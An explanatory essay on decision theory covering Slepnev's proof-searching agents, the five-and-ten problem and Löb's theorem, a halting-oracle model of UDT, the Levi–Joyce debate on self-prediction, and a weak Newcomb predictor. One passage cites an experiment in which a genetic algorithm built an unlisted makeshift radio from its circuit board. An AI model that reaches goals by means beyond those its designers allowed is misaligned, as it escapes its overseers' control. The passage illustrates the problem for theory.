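Some researchers have tried to make sense of FDT's impossible suppositions by studying a program that can read its own source code and prove theorems about what it will do. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). Nothing in his model is random, and no facts about the world are hidden from the agent, so any options it has must have another source.

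### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev's model consists of two programs. The first, agent(), returns a number that stands for an act. The second, world(), runs agent() and returns the resulting payoff. The agent can read the code of both. Here is Newcomb's problem in this form, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
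    return opaque + extra
```

The line that sets "opaque" is the prediction, which the predictor makes by running the agent's own code. The next line adds the $1,000 from the transparent box if the agent takes both. The agent decides as follows:

1. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u".
2. When the search ends, it picks the statement with the largest u.
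3. It returns the a in that statement.

Two such statements are easy to prove here. If we put 1 in place of agent(), the code gives $1,000,000, and if we put 2, it gives $1,000. The agent can prove both without looking at its own code, so it returns 1 and gets the million.

But the agent returns only one number, so one of these statements has a false first half. In elementary logic, that makes the statement true whatever its second half says, as with Goodman's unheated butter. So if the agent doesn't return 2, "If agent() returns 2, then world() returns $5 billion" is also true. If the agent found a proof of that statement, it would return 2, because $5 billion is the largest figure. But world() would then return $1,000, so the agent would have proved something false. If its axioms prove only truths, it never finds such a proof. The statement it acts on always has a true first half, because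 acting on the statement makes that half true.

Nesov, who introduced the counterfactual mugging, develops this idea in *Controlling Constant Programs*. He points out that world() takes no input, so the agent has nothing to vary. If we replaced every mention of agent() with the agent's code, we would have one long program with a fixed result. The predictor might also run a different program, agent2(), that always gives the same output but looks nothing like agent(). If the problem came with an input marked "your act", the agent would tend to vary that input and hold the prediction fixed, as a follower of CDT does. Nesov thinks the agent should start without such an input and work out what depends on its decision. If it can prove that agent2() always matches agent(), it will find that the box is full if it one-boxes.

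Proof search partly answers critics who ask where FDT's graph comes from. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain that drawing the graph requires a way to recognize copies of the agent's algorithm, even in another programming language, and a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects others that merely resemble it. An agent that searches for proofs needs neither, because a proof about the payoff already accounts for every copy. But the method covers only what the agent can prove, which Soares and Fallenstein note is a problem in worlds that involve chance. If a predictor is right 99% of the time because she has a rough idea of how the agent thinks, there may be no theorem about the payoff for the agent to prove.

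### The five-and-ten problem

Proof search can also go badly wrong in a much simpler choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Surprisingly, if the agent searches for long enough, it always finds a proof and takes the $5.

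If the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because an if-then statement counts as true when its first half is false. Taking the $5 then looks better, so the agent takes it. This reasoning is circular, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains how the agent could start it. By the theorem, a formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove P if it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Here, P is the statement that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0.

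1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof, and it will take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first part of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second part is true as well, because its "if" is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own formal system can carry out this reasoning.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

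Every statement in this argument is true, so the agent can't find its mistake by checking for false beliefs. Thinking longer doesn't help either, and since the agent never takes the $10, it never sees what would have happened if it had.

Slepnev's first agent is less vulnerable because it acts on the largest payoff it has found and can easily prove that taking the $10 yields $10. Searching for short proofs first would also work in this simple world. But *Embedded Agency* points out that if we replace the world with a more convoluted program with the same payoffs, the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 gets longer, while the spurious proof hardly changes. An agent that acts on the first comparison it finds may then take the $5 again.

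An agent can't be sure that its hardware will work, so it can give every act some probability. This helps EDT, because conditional probabilities are undefined for an act with probability zero. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) shows that the defined values can still favor the worse act. Suppose an agent is nearly certain to take the worse of two acts, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it assumes that it takes the better act, it infers that it has been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so the better act looks worse. The agent has confused what might cause the act with what would follow from it, as an EDT follower does who gives up smoking because smoking is evidence of a lesion.

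*Embedded Agency* considers having the agent occasionally try each act at random, so that it can learn from experience how good the results of each one are. This helps only if the agent faces similar choices often enough.

An agent who follows CDT and has a causal graph avoids the five-and-ten problem. Even if she is certain she won't take the $10, she can set her act in the graph to "take the $10" and follow the arrows to a payoff of $10. But someone has to draw the graph first, and Soares and Fallenstein observe that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors, not a single node labelled "the agent's act".

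### Doing whatever it can prove it won't do

In December 2011 Slepnev published a repair that he and Nesov had worked out, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. With one, the agent can find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, by asking whether a search for the proof would ever end. No ordinary computer can do this, so the model is a definition of what it would be to choose well, and nobody could run it. The agent uses a formal system S, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and proceeds like this:

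1. If S proves that the agent won't do a certain act, the agent does that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, it finds a payoff u such that S proves "if the agent does this act, the payoff is u".
3. It does the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. He then uses two lemmas to show that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

**Lemma 1.** S proves from the world's code alone that the payoff is $1,000,000 if the agent one-boxes and $1,000 if it two-boxes.

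**Lemma 2.** If S proves only truths, it doesn't prove any other payoff for either act. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing pays $42. The payoff can't be both $42 and $1,000,000, so S would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. But then the first step would make the agent one-box, and S would have proved something false.

The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes. It also takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. If S proved both that taking the $10 yields $10 and that it yields nothing, S would have proved that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent would respond by taking it. The spurious proof that Löb's theorem made a problem would therefore no longer lead the agent to take the $5.

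If S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the first step never determines what the agent does. But it does prevent the agent from proving in S what it will do. If S proved that the agent one-boxes, it would also prove that the agent doesn't two-box, and the agent would then two-box. We can work out that the agent one-boxes because we assume that S is sound. S can't prove its own soundness, and Slepnev confirms in the comments that S can't prove the second lemma.

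The earlier model depended on an arbitrary limit on the length of proofs. In the new one, the agent does whatever act S proves to be best, but in many cases S proves no act to be best. If S proves no payoff for some act, the agent can't make the comparison, and Slepnev's program is instructed to "break down and cry". The method works for twins with the same code and the same payoffs. For games in which the players' payoffs differ, the researchers had "no foothold at all", according to the discussion under the post.

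### What the proofs don't establish

If the agent one-boxes after proving that two-boxing pays $1,000, it doesn't follow that it would have got $1,000 by two-boxing. A commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post explains why. Suppose an agent proves that act 1 pays $5 and act 2 pays $1,000, so it does act 2. It will get $1,000, but all the argument guarantees about act 1 is that the agent found a certain theorem about it during the search.

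The same commenter gives an example in which true conditionals lead an agent to the worse act. The world pays $1,000 for act 1 and $5 for act 2. Instead of searching for proofs, the agent relies on a module that estimates how probable mathematical statements are. The module assigns 99% probability to "if I do act 1, I get $1" and to "if I do act 2, I get $5". So the agent does act 2 and gets $5, which is $995 less than act 1 would have paid. Both statements are true, the first because the agent doesn't do act 1. The agent in the halting-oracle model avoids this mistake because it compares only payoffs S can prove, and the first step stops S from ruling out an act.

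A causal decision theorist can accept all the theorems and still two-box, because she compares acts while holding the prediction fixed. The model can't represent this, because the program runs agent() for both the prediction and the act, and the two runs can't differ. Slepnev's result shows that an agent can reason consistently from the one-boxer's supposition, but not that the supposition is the right one for deciding what to do, since the choice of program already assumes it.

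The method also works only from the agent's own point of view. In their 2015 paper, Soares and Fallenstein use a similar procedure that goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and returns the first act it can prove leads to the payoff being checked. They apply it to a different program, which always chooses Low, to find that program's best act. High would yield 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Since the program provably never chooses Medium, the procedure can prove "if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3". If the procedure checks Medium before High, it returns Medium.

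This can't happen when the procedure evaluates itself. Suppose it could prove that it doesn't do a certain act. It could then prove that this act leads to the best payoff, so it would either do the act, which contradicts the proof, or do another act that it had already proved leads to the best payoff. So either the agent gets the best payoff, or there is no act it can prove it won't do. But an observer who wants to say that someone else ought to have chosen High doesn't have this protection, so she needs another account of what that agent could have got.

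### Options as what the agent doesn't know

A simpler account of "could", which came up in connection with determinism, counts an act as an option as long as the agent can't yet rule it out. The two accounts agree about most ordinary choices, but under the simpler one, an agent that understood itself better would have fewer options, and one that could predict its decision perfectly would have none. The agent in the halting-oracle model has complete access to its own code and an impossible amount of computing power. It still has both options because it is built to do any act that S rules out.

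The proofs also give the agent outcomes to compare. An agent can't work out what one-boxing would bring just from not knowing whether it will one-box, so the simpler account doesn't explain how a could/would/should algorithm gets the numbers it assigns to its options.

Both accounts must start with a list of candidate acts. A person may not know whether she will sneeze in the next minute, but sneezing isn't one of her options. In Slepnev's model, the programmer writes the list. In their 2014 paper, Soares and Fallenstein warn that this may be hard when the boundary between the agent and its surroundings is unclear. They mention an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. It used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A programmer listing the system's options beforehand would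 probably have left that one out.

The rule of defying one's own predictions resembles a puzzle about free will. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who tries to do the opposite of whatever a prediction machine says he will do. If Bob sees the prediction, either the machine is wrong or he doesn't defy it. The same puzzle arises if Bob is good at predicting himself and inclined to do the opposite. The halting-oracle model resolves it by leaving the agent without a prediction to defy. Other people can still predict the agent, as long as they don't add their prediction to the axioms it reasons from.

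The rule would be dangerous for a person, because someone who became convinced that she would never jump off a bridge would have to jump. The agent is safe only because its formal system never proves anything false, whereas people often convince themselves of false things. So the model shows how a deterministic system could have options, but it is unlikely to describe how people have them. A woman who is sure she will order the fish can still order the steak without following such a rule.

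### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Philosophers were already arguing about whether someone can predict an act while deciding whether to do it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who comes into some money and says he will gamble it away. He agrees that there are better uses for it, but says he is only predicting what he will do, based on good evidence about himself. Something seems wrong with his attitude, because he is speculating about something that is his to decide.

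Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends two claims about this. His weak thesis is that an agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. His strong thesis is that she shouldn't assign any probabilities to them at all. His argument for the strong thesis uses a bet:

1. An agent can choose a or b, and she prefers a. Someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she chooses a.
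2. She can guarantee that she wins by choosing a, which she wants to do anyway. So she should be willing to pay any price up to $100.
3. If the price she would pay measures her probability, she is certain that she will choose a.
4. Then b isn't a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it isn't an option.
5. The same argument removes every option that she thinks is inferior. A theory of rational choice would then have nothing left to rule out.

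Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have such probabilities. He allows that she could have them without contradicting herself if she doesn't use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they would then be useless.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that we can't infer what the agent would pay for the bet by itself from what she would pay for it combined with option a. Levi answered that a bet "by itself" makes sense only if she isn't currently deciding between a and b. Joyce replied in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that Levi's argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. If betting can't reveal how likely an agent thinks she is to do something, her belief may still be coherent, only hard to measure.

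Joyce also thinks that these beliefs play a part in deliberation. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) sets out his account in detail. If an agent's belief that she will decide on an act makes her decide on it, the belief is evidence for itself. She can therefore ignore her earlier evidence about what she is likely to do, and base her confidence that she will do each act on how good it looks. Joyce agrees that it would be absurd to reason "I will probably do this, so I should". He prevents this by leaving the probabilities of acts out of the calculation of their expected values.

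Joyce's treatment of the Murder Lesion case relies on such probabilities. While the agent is deliberating, they are predictions about her behaviour. Once she has finished, Joyce interprets them as measures of the strength of her motives. If she ends up with a 40% probability of shooting, she can believe that 40% of people with her motives shoot without believing that there is a 40% chance that she will.

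Liu and Price think that Levi and Joyce disagree mostly about words. They trace Levi's side to Frank Ramsey, who measured degrees of belief by willingness to bet. Ramsey thought that an agent can make it true or false that she performs a present act, and isn't trying to discover whether it is true. Joyce agrees, but calls the agent's growing intention a kind of belief. Liu and Price also imagine an agent whose phone uses his purchases and restaurant bookings to estimate how likely he is to do various things. We could count the phone's estimates as his probabilities, but this wouldn't change how he deliberates.

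The difference matters more for someone writing a program. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has a self-fulfilling belief of the kind Joyce describes, that it won't take the $10. The belief is true, and it does harm only when the agent uses it to calculate what the $10 is worth. Slepnev's repair follows Levi in stopping the agent from ruling out any of its acts. A program built on Joyce's view could know what it was going to do, but it would have to keep that knowledge out of its evaluations. It would then need conditionals that still make sense when the if-clause is known to be false, such as those a causal graph provides.

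Joyce lets agents ignore evidence about their own acts only while they are deciding on those acts. So if the gambler is deciding today whether to let his sister look after the money, he should take seriously the evidence that he would gamble it away tomorrow. Once he is in the casino, that evidence doesn't settle whether he should bet.

### A predictor weaker than the agent

So far the predictor has run the agent's code. Suppose instead that she has limited computing power. She searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the agent will one-box. If she finds one, she fills the opaque box. Otherwise she leaves it empty. The agent has far more computing power and can work through her whole search while deciding what to do.

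An agent that learns what is in the opaque box before it chooses will two-box, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever it finds. The predictor therefore can't prove that the agent one-boxes, so the agent gets only $1,000. A much cruder program that just returns "one-box" gets the million, because the predictor can easily prove what it will do.

| Program | Does the predictor find a proof of one-boxing? | Payoff |
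|---|---|---|
| Returns "one-box" immediately | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxes for reasons that take too long to check | No | $0 |
| Works through the predictor's search and two-boxes | No | $1,000 |

The programs in the top two rows both one-box, but one gets a million dollars and the other gets nothing, so the problem is unfair by the test that compares agents who would act alike. In the comments on the halting-oracle model, the researchers group it with the "unfair" problems they had no good account of. But this predictor is trying to foresee an act, not to reward a theory or punish a gene. She runs out of time, which could happen to any real predictor.

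*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses models of this case and finds that the agent's formal system proves that one-boxing yields $0 but doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. The post says two-boxing might be correct here, because the agent's system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. But it presents the result as worrying, since one might have expected the agent's system to prove both statements or neither.

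UDT doesn't clearly avoid the problem. Under UDT, an agent doesn't update on what it observes, but this agent calculated what was in the box from code it had all along, without observing anything. *Embedded Agency* lists as an open problem "logical updatelessness", which would extend UDT to agents that are uncertain about mathematical facts.

The case also makes two standards that usually agree in Newcomb's problem give different answers. One standard is that an agent ought to do what the best algorithm would produce. The best algorithm to have is the short one that one-boxes, so by this standard the agent ought to one-box. Under FDT, the agent ought to give the output that is best for the algorithm it actually has. If that algorithm's reasoning is too long for the predictor to check, she leaves the box empty whatever the agent chooses, so two-boxing is better by $1,000. An agent that one-boxes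 after a long calculation gets nothing, as the middle row of the table shows.

The agent might do better by deciding after using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning. But it would have to choose which calculations to skip before knowing their results. Slepnev's agents can't make that choice, because they search through all the proofs they can reach before they act.
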